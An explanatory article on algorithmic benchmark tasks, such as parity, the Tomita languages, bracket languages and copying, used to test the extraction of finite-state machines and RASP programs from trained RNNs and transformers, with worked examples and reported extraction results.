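# Algorithmic benchmark tasks for testing program extraction from neural networks

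## What is program extraction, and why is it tested on tasks with known answers?

Program extraction takes a trained neural network and produces a symbolic program or machine meant to compute the same function. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the training examples. People with the weights can run the network, but they can't tell from the numbers which procedure it follows or how it will behave on an unfamiliar input. A short program is easier to check because a person can read it line by line and sometimes prove it correct. Attempts to extract such programs go back to the early 1990s. Most tests use small tasks with well-known solutions, such as checking that brackets balance, sorting a list or adding two binary numbers.

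### What goes in and what comes out

Extraction methods differ in how much of the network they use. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) use the weights to rewrite a small network as a very long program, then delete the parts that make little difference to its output. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) run the network on many inputs, sort the internal vectors into groups and look for short rules that link the groups.

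An extractor can also learn a good deal from the network's answers alone. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) use the network as a teacher for a classical learning algorithm that relies on two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string, which takes one run of the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine behaves exactly like the network and, if it doesn't, finds a string on which the two differ. A single run isn't enough to answer an equivalence query. Weiss and her co-authors compare the proposed machine with a rougher one built from the network's internal vectors, rather than trying random strings. Their method therefore looks inside the network, but only to find good test strings.

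The extractor outputs a program in a formal language, called the target language. The three target languages that matter most here are finite-state machines, Python and RASP, a family of small languages modelled on the transformer. Which one suits a network depends on how the network processes sequences.

### Recurrent networks and finite-state machines

A recurrent neural network, or RNN, reads a sequence one item at a time. It carries a list of numbers, the hidden state vector h, from each step to the next. At step t it combines the old vector with the new item x and produces an output y:

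h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), y_t = g(h_t)

The network applies the same functions f and g at every step, so it can read a string of any length, and its only record of the earlier symbols is h.

A finite-state machine works the same way but has a fixed number of states, and it moves between them as it reads symbols. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects strings. It consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a starting state, a subset of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. The transition function corresponds to f, and the accepting states correspond to g. Weiss and colleagues (2018) point out that an RNN that accepts or rejects strings is itself a deterministic state machine, though it may have infinitely many states. Extraction then means finding a finite machine that behaves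 as the network does.

### Parity, worked through

The parity task is to read a string of bits and output 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A machine for this task needs two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone, so the machine never stores the count. On the string 1 0 1 1, the machine moves from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, goes back to Even and ends in Odd. It outputs 1, which is correct because the string has three ones.

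An RNN can do this with a single hidden number. Let h start at 0 and let f(h, x) = |h − x|. On 1 0 1 1 the hidden values are 1, 1, 0, 1, which exactly match the states of the two-state machine. Trained networks rarely produce such round numbers. Suppose that a trained network gives 0.97, 0.95, 0.04, 0.98 on the same string, and that over thousands of strings its hidden values are always close to 0 or close to 1. An extractor can name the first cluster A and the second B, and record that a 1 leads from A to B and from B to A, while a 0 changes nothing. The result is the parity machine with its states renamed. With a hundred hidden numbers instead of one, the clusters lie in a hundred-dimensional space, but the same reasoning applies.

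A cluster counts as a state only if all its vectors give the same output and, when the network reads a given symbol, all move into the same cluster. If small errors grow with each step, the grouping may hold for ten symbols but fail by the thousandth.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched these states form in a real network. They trained an RNN with 100 hidden units on all bit strings up to length 10, and at each stage of training they read off a machine by treating each distinct hidden vector as a state. Early on the machine had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string, which is to say that the network had memorised the examples. Around the moment when the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to a state that already existed. From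 then on the network was right on strings far longer than any it had trained on; the test went up to length 10,000.

Their explanation relies on continuity. Two strings with the same parity need the same answer whatever symbols follow, so if their hidden vectors are already close together, training can quickly reduce the error by moving them closer. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged agreed on all later outputs. Some agreeing pairs did not merge, though, so the finished machine had many more than two states. A standard minimisation algorithm, which combines states that give the same outputs for every further input, reduced it to the two-state machine described above. The mergers also required enough training data and small enough initial weights. Otherwise, the network kept its memorised tree and did no better than chance on strings of length 100.

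### Transformers and RASP

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, keeps one vector for each position in the string and updates all of them together through a fixed number of layers, instead of carrying a hidden state along the string. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position, it scores the positions that can supply information, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The position then receives a weighted average of the information from those positions. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms each position's vector separately. In GPT-style models, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions.

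Since no single function sends each state to the next, van Rossem and Saxe judge that finite-state machines describe transformers less naturally than RNNs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed RASP to fill the gap. A RASP program handles whole sequences at once, with three operations:

- Select compares every pair of positions by a stated rule and marks, for each position, which others it will read.
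- Aggregate averages the values at the marked positions.
- Element-wise operations apply ordinary arithmetic or logic at each position separately.

Select and aggregate together correspond roughly to an attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer), and element-wise operations correspond roughly to an MLP. The correspondence is close enough that *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) does the reverse of extraction and compiles RASP programs into transformer weights.

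Parity shows how differently RASP treats a problem. On 1 0 1 1, let each position select itself and everything before it, a restriction that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, build into their version of select as the default. Aggregating the bits gives the share of ones so far: 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. Multiplying by the number of positions read gives the counts 1, 1, 2, 3. The remainder after division by 2 is 1, 1, 0, 1, exactly the outputs of the two-state machine after each symbol. The machine alternates between two states and the RASP program counts, yet no input can tell them apart. (D-RASP, the dialect that Huang and colleagues extract, replaces the plain average with softmax weights, as in a real transformer.)

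Training may not find such a program even though one exists. Huang and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on parity and kept the one that did best on long strings. It answered 93.9% of strings correctly at the lengths used in training, up to 50 symbols, but only 67.5% at lengths 51 to 100 and 63.2% at lengths 101 to 150, where guessing would give about 50%. Their method could not extract a program from it. Michaud and colleagues did extract correct Python code from an RNN trained on running parity.

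### Why tasks with known answers

The simplest reason for using such tasks is that a reader can compare the extracted program with the textbook algorithm. If a network trained on parity yields a machine that still has 40 states after minimisation, when parity needs only two, then either the network or the extraction is wrong. There is no agreed program for such a comparison when a network is trained to judge film reviews.

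Data are also easy to generate, since a few lines of code can label any number of examples. Researchers can test every short input, since there are only 2,046 non-empty bit strings of length 10 or less. For longer inputs, they can easily test large samples. Michaud and colleagues checked each candidate network on batches of 65,536 examples.

The networks can be tiny, which makes it practical to search for one that is easy to read. The same team defined an ordered space of 75,497,472 possible RNN architectures and searched it for the smallest that solved each task perfectly, because they expected smaller networks to be easier to read. One hidden number was enough for 16 of their 62 tasks, and no task required more than 81.

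The rule that defines the task applies to inputs of any length, so a researcher can train a network on short strings and test it on long ones. Staying correct on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalization. It helps distinguish a network that has learned a general procedure from one that has memorized cases or learned a shortcut.

However, a network may have learned something other than the known answer, and a correct extraction would then have to reproduce its mistakes. Weiss and colleagues (2018) trained an RNN to recognise simple email addresses. It scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but their extractor found within seconds that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

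### What a success rate can hide

An extraction succeeds only if the network learns the task, the extractor returns a program, and the program agrees with the network. A single success rate does not distinguish failures at these three steps, and research groups differ in which failures they count.

Michaud and colleagues dropped every task on which their RNNs fell short of 100% accuracy, so their result of 32 solved tasks out of 62 covers only networks that had already learned the task. Huang and colleagues included tasks that their networks failed to learn. At least one transformer generalized to longer inputs on eight of their eleven algorithmic tasks, and all eight yielded a program. The success rate is therefore 8 out of 11 or 8 out of 8, depending on whether tasks the networks never learned count as extraction failures. For the email network, extraction failed at the last step. The extractor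 proposed a 134-state machine, but the machine's accuracy on the training strings was close to random.

Two measures distinguish these events. Task accuracy is the share of inputs on which a network or program gives the correct answer. Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the extracted program gives the same output as the network, right or wrong. Suppose a network answers 90 of 100 parity questions correctly, and consider three programs that an extractor might return.

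| | Task accuracy | Match accuracy with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 90% | – |
| Program A: the two-state parity machine | 100% | 90% |
| Program B: repeats all ten of the network's mistakes and adds two | 88% | 98% |
| Program C: makes ten mistakes, none on the same strings as the network | 90% | 80% |

Program B describes the network best, even though Program A scores highest on the task. Program C has the same score as the network but describes it worst. In general, if the network is right on a share a of the inputs and the program on a share b, match accuracy lies between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. When the network is perfect, a equals 1 and both limits equal b, so match accuracy equals the program's accuracy on the task. This is why Michaud and colleagues lost little by defining success as a program that solves the task with 100% accuracy. If the network makes mistakes, only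 match accuracy measures how well the program describes the network.

The figure also depends on how strictly matches are counted and which inputs are used. Huang and colleagues count a match only if the program and network agree at every position scored in training, so one wrong symbol in a sorted list of thirty makes the whole example a mismatch. They consider extraction successful if at least 90% of examples match. They test on lengths up to 150, three times the training limit, so the program must also match the network on inputs where the network may fail. Poorly chosen inputs can make a useless program score well. Almost no random string of letters, digits and punctuation is an email address, so a machine that rejects everything would agree with a good email recogniser on nearly all of them. Weiss and colleagues (2018) got exactly that machine when they tried a simpler extraction method,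 which clusters the hidden vectors once at the start, on their email network.

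## Which tasks are used, and what must a network remember to solve them?

The tasks differ mainly in how much of the input a network must remember. Computing parity requires remembering one bit, however long the string is, while copying a string requires remembering all of it. Other tasks need a counter or a stack, and no finite-state machine can solve them at every input length. The memory a task needs therefore also limits which target languages could describe a correct network.

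For tasks that accept or reject strings, this memory can be measured exactly. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same answer. In parity, 1 and 010 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of ones. A network can treat them the same way, but it must distinguish 1 from 11. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite-state machine can solve such a task exactly when the number of groups of equivalent beginnings is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state for each group (Marzouk, 2020, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*).

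A transformer has no running state, so "memory" means what it must be able to compute at a given position from the earlier ones.

### The seven Tomita languages

Tomita (1982), in *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing*, tested a program that learned finite-state machines from sample strings. It adjusted a machine step by step until the machine accepted all the positive samples and none of the negative ones. The experiments did not involve neural networks, but researchers who extract machines from RNNs later adopted Tomita's seven languages as their standard test. All seven use the symbols 0 and 1. The last column of the table shows how many of the 1,024 strings of length 10 belong to each language.

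| Language | Accepted strings | Accepts | Rejects | States in the smallest machine | Accepted at length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only 1s | 111 | 110 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 1010 | 101 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | No odd run of 1s with an odd run of 0s right after it | 1001 | 10 | 5 | 312 |
| 4 | No 000 anywhere | 00100 | 1000 | 4 | 504 |
| 5 | An even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 0101 | 0111 | 4 | 512 |
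| 6 | Number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 000 | 001 | 3 | 342 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any block may be empty | 0110 | 1010 | 5 | 176 |

The state counts come from grouping equivalent beginnings of strings, with one state per group. In language 2, a beginning may consist of complete pairs, end in a 1 that still needs its 0, or already contain a mistake. This gives three states, the last of which is a dead state, meaning a rejecting state that the machine cannot leave. Language 1 needs one live state and a dead state. Language 4 needs three live states, for zero, one or two 0s at the end of the string so far, and a dead state. Language 7 needs a live state for each of its four blocks and a dead state for strings that would need a fifth.

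Languages 5 and 6 have no dead state, because any string can be extended to one in the language. For language 5, a network must remember two parities, which takes four states. For language 6, it must remember a remainder of 0, 1 or 2, which takes three.

Language 3 takes more care. Its machine has these five states:

- A: nothing is at stake, because the latest run of 1s has an even length so far or ended with one (the machine also starts here).
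- B: the current run of 1s has an odd length so far.
- C: an odd run of 1s has ended, and the run of 0s after it has an odd length so far.
- D: an odd run of 1s has ended, and the run of 0s after it has an even length so far.
- E: the dead state, which the machine enters if a 1 arrives in state C.

The machine accepts in A, B and D. It must reject in C, but another 0 would repair the string, so C isn't dead.

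Published state counts don't all agree with the table. Weiss and colleagues put the largest machines at five states, as here, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a range of three to six. Papers also treat the dead state differently. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, regard it as undefined and leave it out, so their machine for (ab)\*, which is language 2 in other letters, has two states instead of three. By that convention the seven sizes are 1, 2, 4, 3, 4, 3 and 4. Leaving out a state can't explain a count of six. Adding one to every machine, for instance to handle an end-of-string marker, would turn two-to-five into three-to-six, but that is a guess, and the smallest machines don't need the extra state. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning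 Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted machines from RNNs and minimised them. In the better of their two settings, the sizes match the table for every language except 6, on which the RNN itself made mistakes.

Differences in how papers word language 3 cause more trouble than the counting. Wang and colleagues require that an even number of 0s always follow an odd number of 1s, which most naturally refers only to the next run of 0s. Weiss and colleagues use a regular expression that bans an odd run of 0s anywhere after an odd run of 1s. The shortest string on which these versions disagree is 100110. The first version accepts it because two 0s follow the single 1, while the second rejects it because the final run of 0s is odd and comes after that single 1. Both versions need five states, and their machines differ in only one transition. When the machine reads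 a 1 in state D, the first version moves to B and the second stays in D. At length 10 the second version accepts 274 strings instead of 312, so a flawless extraction could score 96% if it were graded against the other version. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) has a third wording, which bans every substring made of an odd number of 1s and then an odd number of 0s. Taken literally, this bans 10 itself, so the language would contain only strings of 0s followed by 1s, and three states would be enough to recognize it.

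*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) includes the Tomita languages in a suite of 27, nine of which need counters. The rest are regular, and the paper divides them into star-free and non-star-free. A star-free language can be described using only union, complement and concatenation, without the star that means "repeat any number of times". Language 2 is star-free even though it is usually written as (10)\*, because it contains exactly the strings that don't start with 0, don't end with 1 and don't contain 00 or 11. Languages 3, 5 and 6 are not star-free, since each requires counting in cycles of two or three. The suite also has languages that test only cyclic counting, such as (aa)\*, which accepts strings of a's of even length. Its regular languages reappear in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization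 in Transformers* (2024). One of them, over the symbols 0, 1 and 2, accepts a string if its last symbol other than 2 is a 0, which takes two states to track no matter how many 2s follow.

### Nested brackets

A Dyck language contains the strings of correctly nested brackets. With one type of bracket and a limit n on the depth, Bhattamishra and colleagues define it by a recursion, in which a opens a bracket and b closes it:

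D_0 = {ε}, D_n = (a D_{n−1} b)\*

Here ε is the empty string. D_1 is (ab)\*, which is Tomita's language 2 again, and D_2 is (a(ab)\*b)\*. The string aabb belongs to D_2, but aaabbb does not because it reaches depth 3. A machine for D_n needs n + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to n and one for strings that have already broken a rule.

Without the depth limit, no finite number of states is enough. If i and j are different, a beginning of i opening brackets isn't equivalent to one of j, because adding i closing brackets completes only the first. Since i can be any number, there are infinitely many groups. A single counter is enough to solve the problem. It goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket, must never fall below zero, and must end at zero. Bhattamishra and colleagues show how a transformer can manage without storing a counter. If each opening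 bracket has the value +1 and each closing bracket the value −1, then attention that averages over everything so far gives the depth divided by the length, which is 1/3 for "[[]".

The same suite includes other languages that need counters. In prefix notation, where operators come before their arguments, "∧~01" is a valid Boolean expression and "~10" is not. A network can check this by counting the values still needed. The count starts at 1. "∧" (and) raises it by one because it supplies one value but needs two, "~" (not) leaves it unchanged, and each 0 or 1 lowers it by one. In "~10" the count reaches zero before the last symbol, so the final 0 is extra.

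When there are several types of bracket, the network must remember the order of the open brackets as well as their number. After "([" the next closing bracket has to be "]", and after "[(" it has to be ")". Two counters, one for each type, would wrongly accept "([)]". (Bhattamishra and colleagues use a separate task, Shuffle-2, whose language consists of the strings that pass this weaker test.) Ten opening brackets of two types can come in 1,024 orders, and each order requires a different closing sequence. Two counters could distinguish only 11 cases, one for each possible number of round brackets.

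This task suits a stack, where the network puts each opening bracket on top and can remove only the top one. Merrill and Tsilivis point out that adding a stack to a finite-state machine lets it recognize context-free languages, which include most nested grammars, rather than only regular ones. Brackets of several types represent the whole context-free class. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) cites a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger that every context-free language can be produced from such a bracket language by filtering it with a regular language and relabeling the symbols. If the nesting depth is limited, a finite-state machine is enough, but it can still be large. With two types and depth 3, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, so the machine has 16 states including the dead state, compared with five for one type.

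### Modular sums and binary numbers

"Modular arithmetic" refers to two different tasks. In the first, the network reads numbers one at a time and outputs their running sum modulo m (the remainder after division by m). With m = 5, the input 3 4 1 gives 3, 2, 3. The network has to remember only the current remainder, so m states are enough for an input of any length. Parity is the same task with m = 2.

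The second task has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and one output, a + b mod p. With p = 113, the inputs 100 and 50 give 37. The network needs both numbers but doesn't have to keep a running total. The whole task is a table of p² entries, 12,769 in this case. Because there are always two inputs, researchers can't test on longer ones, so they train on some of the pairs and test on the others. This shows whether the network has found a rule that fills in the missing entries. A finite-state machine would describe such a rule poorly, since it would more or less spell out the table.

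Binary tasks also come in two kinds. A bitwise operation treats each position separately. For example, exclusive or gives 1 where two bits differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 0110. An RNN that receives the two strings one pair of bits at a time has nothing to remember. In binary addition, each position also depends on the carry from the position to its right. When adding 0110 and 0111 (6 and 7), the rightmost position is 0 + 1, which gives 1. The next is 1 + 1, which gives 0 with a carry. The third is 1 + 1 plus the carry, which gives 1 with another carry, and the last is 0 + 0 plus the carry, which gives 1. The answer is 1101, or 13.

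A network that adds two numbers needs only one bit of memory, for the carry, if it reads the lowest bits first. If it reads the highest bits first and must output each bit of the sum immediately, no amount of memory is enough, because the answer depends on bits it hasn't seen. For example, adding 1 to 0111 changes all four digits, while adding 1 to 0110 changes only the last, so the order in which the bits are presented is part of the task. Many of the 62 tasks on which Michaud and colleagues trained their RNNs involve integer and bit operations like these.

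### Sorting, copying and counting

Another group of tasks comes from research on transformers. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used tasks such as copying, sorting and counting to test a conjecture that links short RASP programs to length generalization. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* combines algorithmic tasks with the regular languages from Bhattamishra and colleagues. Huang and colleagues also use both kinds.

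Sorting turns 5 2 8 into 2 5 8. The order of the input doesn't matter, so the network needs only the number of times each token occurs. If all tokens are different, a transformer can, at each step, find the smallest input token larger than the last one it wrote. With repeats, as in 5 2 5, this rule would skip the second 5, so the network must also track how many 5s it still has to write.

Copying turns a b c into a b c, so the network must remember both the letters and their order. A string of 50 letters from a 26-letter alphabet takes about 235 bits to store, while the same letters without their order take about 66. An RNN has to store the whole string in its hidden vector before it writes the first letter. A transformer can look back at the input, so it has to find the right position to copy from.

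If no token occurs twice, a transformer can copy a string by finding the token it just wrote in the input and writing the one that follows. In the input a b a c, this rule fails after an a, because the next token could be b or c. Matching the last two tokens instead of one would help here, but not in general. With only two symbols there are eight possible blocks of three, and a string of length 11 contains nine such blocks, so at least one must occur twice, often with different symbols after it. The same argument applies to blocks of any fixed length once the string is long enough. The network can instead copy by position, writing the fifth input token as the fifth output token, but then it depends on its position labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that such labels may explain failures on long strings in their own tasks, since the labels for late positions never occurred in training.

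Papers use "counting" for at least three tasks:

- A running count gives the number of ones so far, so that 1 0 1 1 becomes 1 1 2 3. The number can grow without limit, and no finite-state machine can keep it.
- Counting up starts from two numbers and lists everything between them, so that 3 and 7 become 3 4 5 6 7. It requires no tally. The network adds one to the number it has just written and stops when it reaches the second input.
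- Majority asks which symbol occurs more often. For 1 0 1 1 0 the answer is 1. An RNN needs the difference between the two counts, which is again unlimited, even though the answer is a single symbol. A transformer can average the bits instead and check whether the result, here 3/5, is more than one half.

### How researchers make the data

The simplest training set for a formal language pairs each string with one label, accept or reject. Merrill and Tsilivis also label every prefix of the string. For the string ab in the language (ab)\*, the labels are accept for the empty string, reject for a, and accept for ab. The network then learns from each symbol, and the extractor can read off an answer at each state.

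Bhattamishra and colleagues use only strings that belong to the language. After each symbol, their networks predict the set of symbols that may come next. For the string aabb in D_2, the correct sets are {a, b} after the first a, {b} after the second because the depth limit rules out a third, {a, b} after the first b, and {a} after the last. A test string counts as correct only if the network gets every set right. For some languages, such as parity, either bit may always come next, so the test is informative only if the network also predicts whether the string may end. A network that sees only correct strings never reaches the dead state in training, so the data don't determine what it does after an illegal symbol, which matters for extraction.

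Tasks with accept-or-reject labels need examples of incorrect strings, and random ones are often too easy to reject. Of the roughly one million strings of 20 square brackets, only 16,796 are correctly nested. A network that only checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal accepts all of these and rejects 84% of random incorrect strings. It therefore scores 92% on a test set with equal shares of both, even though it would accept "][". At length 50 it scores about 95%, so the flaw is harder to detect with longer strings.

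Weiss and colleagues created harder negative examples for languages such as brackets and email addresses by making up to nine changes to a valid string, adding, removing, changing or moving characters. A network that only compares the number of opening and closing brackets will still correctly reject a string with one bracket deleted, because the totals no longer match. If moving a bracket makes the string invalid, the totals stay equal and the network wrongly accepts it.

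The balance between accepted and rejected strings also matters. Wang and colleagues note that languages 1, 2 and 7 accept very few strings, whereas language 5 accepts exactly half of those with even length. For the Tomita networks, Weiss and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of accepted and rejected strings in the training sets where possible, but drew their validation strings uniformly at random, up to 1,000 at each of ten lengths from 1 to 28. For language 2, that gives about 7,100 validation strings, of which perhaps two are accepted. A network that rejected every string would meet the 99.9% accuracy required on this set, but would fail the separate requirement of 100% accuracy on the training set.

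Test lengths vary just as much. Wang and colleagues drew training and test strings from the same range, at most 16 symbols. Merrill and Tsilivis trained on strings of length 100 and validated on length 200. Bhattamishra and colleagues mostly used 10,000 training strings of up to 50 symbols and 2,000 test strings from each longer range, such as 51 to 100. For sparse languages they used every available string, but (ab)\* has only 25 non-empty strings up to length 50, so a perfect score on such a language is based on very few cases.

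### Tasks and memory side by side

The memory column lists what a network must remember if it reads the input once, from the lowest bits up for addition and from left to right for every other task.

| Task | Memory needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | One bit | 1 0 1 1 → odd |
| Tomita languages | Two to five states | Language 4: 1000 → reject |
| One bracket type, depth at most n | Current depth, plus a dead state | D_2: aabb → accept |
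| One bracket type, any depth | A counter | ] → accept |
| Several bracket types, any depth | A stack | ([)] → reject |
| Running sum modulo m | The current remainder | m = 5: 3 4 1 → 3 2 3 |
| a + b mod p | The first number, until the second arrives | p = 113: 100, 50 → 37 |
| Bitwise exclusive or | None beyond the current pair of bits | 1100, 1010 → 0110 |
| Binary addition | One carry bit | 0110 + 0111 → 1101 |
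| Sorting | How often each token occurs | 5 2 5 → 2 5 5 |
| Copying | The whole sequence in order | a b a c → a b a c |
| Running count | A counter | 1 0 1 1 → 1 1 2 3 |
| Counting up | The last number written and the end point | 3, 7 → 3 4 5 6 7 |
| Majority | The difference between two counts | 1 0 1 1 0 → 1 |

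## How reliably can the right machine be recovered from RNNs trained on Tomita and bracket grammars?

Extraction from RNNs trained on the Tomita languages usually returns the right machine, provided the network has learned the language almost perfectly. It is much less reliable when training stops early or when the language consists of nested brackets. Marzouk notes that each regular language has only one smallest machine, so a researcher can check the result by minimising the extracted machine and comparing it with the known one, ignoring the names of the states.

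If the network makes mistakes, the machine that best describes it differs from the machine for the grammar it was trained on. Several results below depend on which of these two machines the researchers were trying to recover.

### Dividing up the hidden space

The oldest approach divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and treats each region as a state. In Omlin and Giles's 1996 version, the extractor cuts the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With q = 2 and a cut at 0.5, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls into the region (1, 0, 0). The extractor starts from the network's initial vector, feeds in each symbol of the alphabet and records the region where the new vector lands. It repeats this from every new region until no more appear. The first vector to reach a region represents the whole region, so it determines whether that state accepts and where its transitions lead.

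The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Omlin and Giles used 8 hidden units, which gives 256 cells when q = 2, but 50 hidden units give about 10^15. Weiss and colleagues tried this method on networks with 50 to 500 hidden units, and it did not complete a machine within 1,000 seconds. The partial machines often had more than 60,000 states, and almost every string of length 1,000 left the explored part. On strings that stayed inside it, the partial machines often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time.

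Later researchers replaced the fixed grid with clustering. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, proceed in four steps:

1. Run the network on many strings and collect every hidden vector.
2. Sort the vectors into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places K centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one.
3. For each cluster and symbol, count where the vectors go next and keep only the most frequent destination.
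4. Minimise the resulting machine.

The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, K, in advance. If K is too small, vectors that belong to different states share a cluster, and the same symbol seems to lead from that cluster to two different states. If K is too large, the machine has duplicate states, but minimisation removes them.

### Learning from queries

Weiss and colleagues use L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* keeps a table in which each row stands for the beginning of a string and each column for an ending. Each entry records whether the network accepts the string formed by joining the two. L\* treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state until a new column makes their rows differ.

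Suppose a network has learned Tomita 2, the language in which 10 repeats any number of times. At first the table has one column, for the empty ending. The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, so L\* needs two states. It also rejects 0, so 0 shares a state with 1 for now. From that state, a 0 leads back to the start, because the network accepts 10, and a 1 leads to the same state, because the network rejects 11.

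The first proposed machine therefore has an accepting start state and one rejecting state. Either symbol leads from the start to the rejecting state, and a 0 leads back. It wrongly accepts 00, the shortest string on which it differs from the network. An equivalence query returns 00 as a counterexample, and L\* adds the ending 0 as a second column. The prefixes 1 and 0 now have different rows, because the network accepts 10 and rejects 00.

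| Beginning | Nothing added | 0 added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Reject | Start |
| 1 | Reject | Accept | Waiting for a 0 |
| 0 | Reject | Reject | Dead |
| 10 | Accept | Reject | Start |
| 11 | Reject | Reject | Dead |
| 00 | Reject | Reject | Dead |
| 01 | Reject | Reject | Dead |

The second proposal is the correct three-state machine. To fill in the table, L\* ran the network on only 11 different strings, none longer than three symbols.

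To answer an equivalence query, Weiss and colleagues divide the hidden space into a few coarse cells and explore them in parallel with the proposed machine. Suppose the vectors for the strings 1 and 0 lie in the same cell, but the three-state machine puts the strings in different states. The extractor finds an ending that one state accepts and the other rejects, here 0, and runs the network on 10 and 00. If the network's output differs from the machine's on either string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the cell was too coarse, and the extractor splits it. The first split can create about a thousand cells, but each later split adds only one, however many dimensions the hidden space has.

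The extractor checks every counterexample on the network itself, so none is false, and every state in the final machine therefore corresponds to a real difference in how the network treats some strings. However, the search can miss counterexamples. In one run on an LSTM (an RNN with learned gates that control what it keeps in memory), the extractor accepted a two-state machine for a network trained on a five-state language, and the match was poor.

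### Merging similar states

Merrill and Tsilivis extract a machine without equivalence queries or a preset number of states. They first build a prefix tree, a machine with one state for each distinct prefix of the strings in a sample. The string 1010, for example, gives five states, for the empty string, 1, 10, 101 and 1010. Each state stores the decision and hidden vector that the network produces after reading the prefix.

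The extractor then merges two states if the network gives both the same label and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors exceeds 1 − κ for some small κ, meaning the vectors point in nearly the same direction. In the example, the states for the empty string, 10 and 1010 should merge, and so should those for 1 and 101. These merges create a loop, so the machine accepts 101010 even though that string wasn't in the sample. Without merging, the tree would reject every string outside the sample.

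Merrill and Tsilivis varied the merging threshold κ on Tomita 2. With κ = 0.5, too many states merged and the machine accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.4, the machine was nearly minimal. With κ = 0.01, it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation removed. A low κ is therefore safer, since minimisation can remove redundant states but can't undo a wrong merge.

Theory also supports choosing 0.01. The hidden values in their RNNs lie between −1 and +1, and long training tends to push them towards those two extremes. If all 100 are exactly −1 or +1, two different vectors have a cosine similarity of at most 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 always separates them.

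### Results on the Tomita languages

Weiss and colleagues trained one network per language, each a GRU (another gated type of RNN) with two layers of 100 units. Their extractor returned the correct machine for all seven languages in under two seconds each. Merrill and Tsilivis used simple RNNs with 100 hidden units and built each prefix tree from 300 strings of length 10. Over five samples of strings per language, they recovered the correct machine every time for languages 1 to 6 and three times for language 7, where accuracy averaged 99.6%. A k-means extractor with 20 clusters also succeeded on the first six languages, but its accuracy on language 7 was only 57%.

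Koul and colleagues build the discrete states into the network. They train a small second network that compresses each hidden vector into a code of 8 or 16 units, each limited to −1, 0 or +1, and then reconstructs the vector from the code. They insert this second network into the RNN so that the hidden vector passes through it at every step. Each code that occurs is a state, and minimisation combines equivalent states. This gave the smallest machine for every language except 6, though language 5 required 16 units. The RNN for language 5 then used 316 codes, which minimisation reduced to the correct four states. With 8 units, the code lost information and the result was a 115-state machine with 96% accuracy.

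The language 6 network scored 99%, and the machines extracted from it had 11 or 12 states instead of three. The extra states may correctly reproduce the network's mistakes. The accuracy figures are rough, though, because each error on the 100-string test set lowers the score by a full percentage point.

The same method worked on some networks that play Atari games. In Pong, a machine with three states got the same score as the original network. In Breakout, the score fell from 773 to 423 at best, partly because the modified network didn't press the fire button after clearing the first board. That situation was rare in the data used to train the codes.

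Wang and colleagues measured how often clustering succeeds. For each language, they trained ten networks from different random starting vectors and ran the extraction on each with every K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 runs. The average success rate was 75%, ranging from 50% on language 3 to 100% on language 1. A sensible choice of K can give a higher average. The training strings had at least three symbols, and the extracted machines needed extra states to represent this minimum. The machine for language 3 needed six states in total, so all 30 runs with K below 6 were certain to fail.

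The choice of K also mattered less in larger networks. On language 3, networks with more than 20 hidden units gave the correct machine for most values of K, while smaller ones worked over a narrower range. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the clusters are better separated in larger networks.

Longer training also helps, even after a network stops making mistakes. Merrill and Tsilivis compared a network trained on language 6 after 2 and 20 epochs (passes through the training data). It scored 100% on the validation strings both times, but they needed far fewer strings to extract the correct machine after 20 epochs. For languages 1 to 6, the extracted machines also tended to have fewer states before minimisation as training continued. This fits the merging of hidden states that van Rossem and Saxe later observed on parity.

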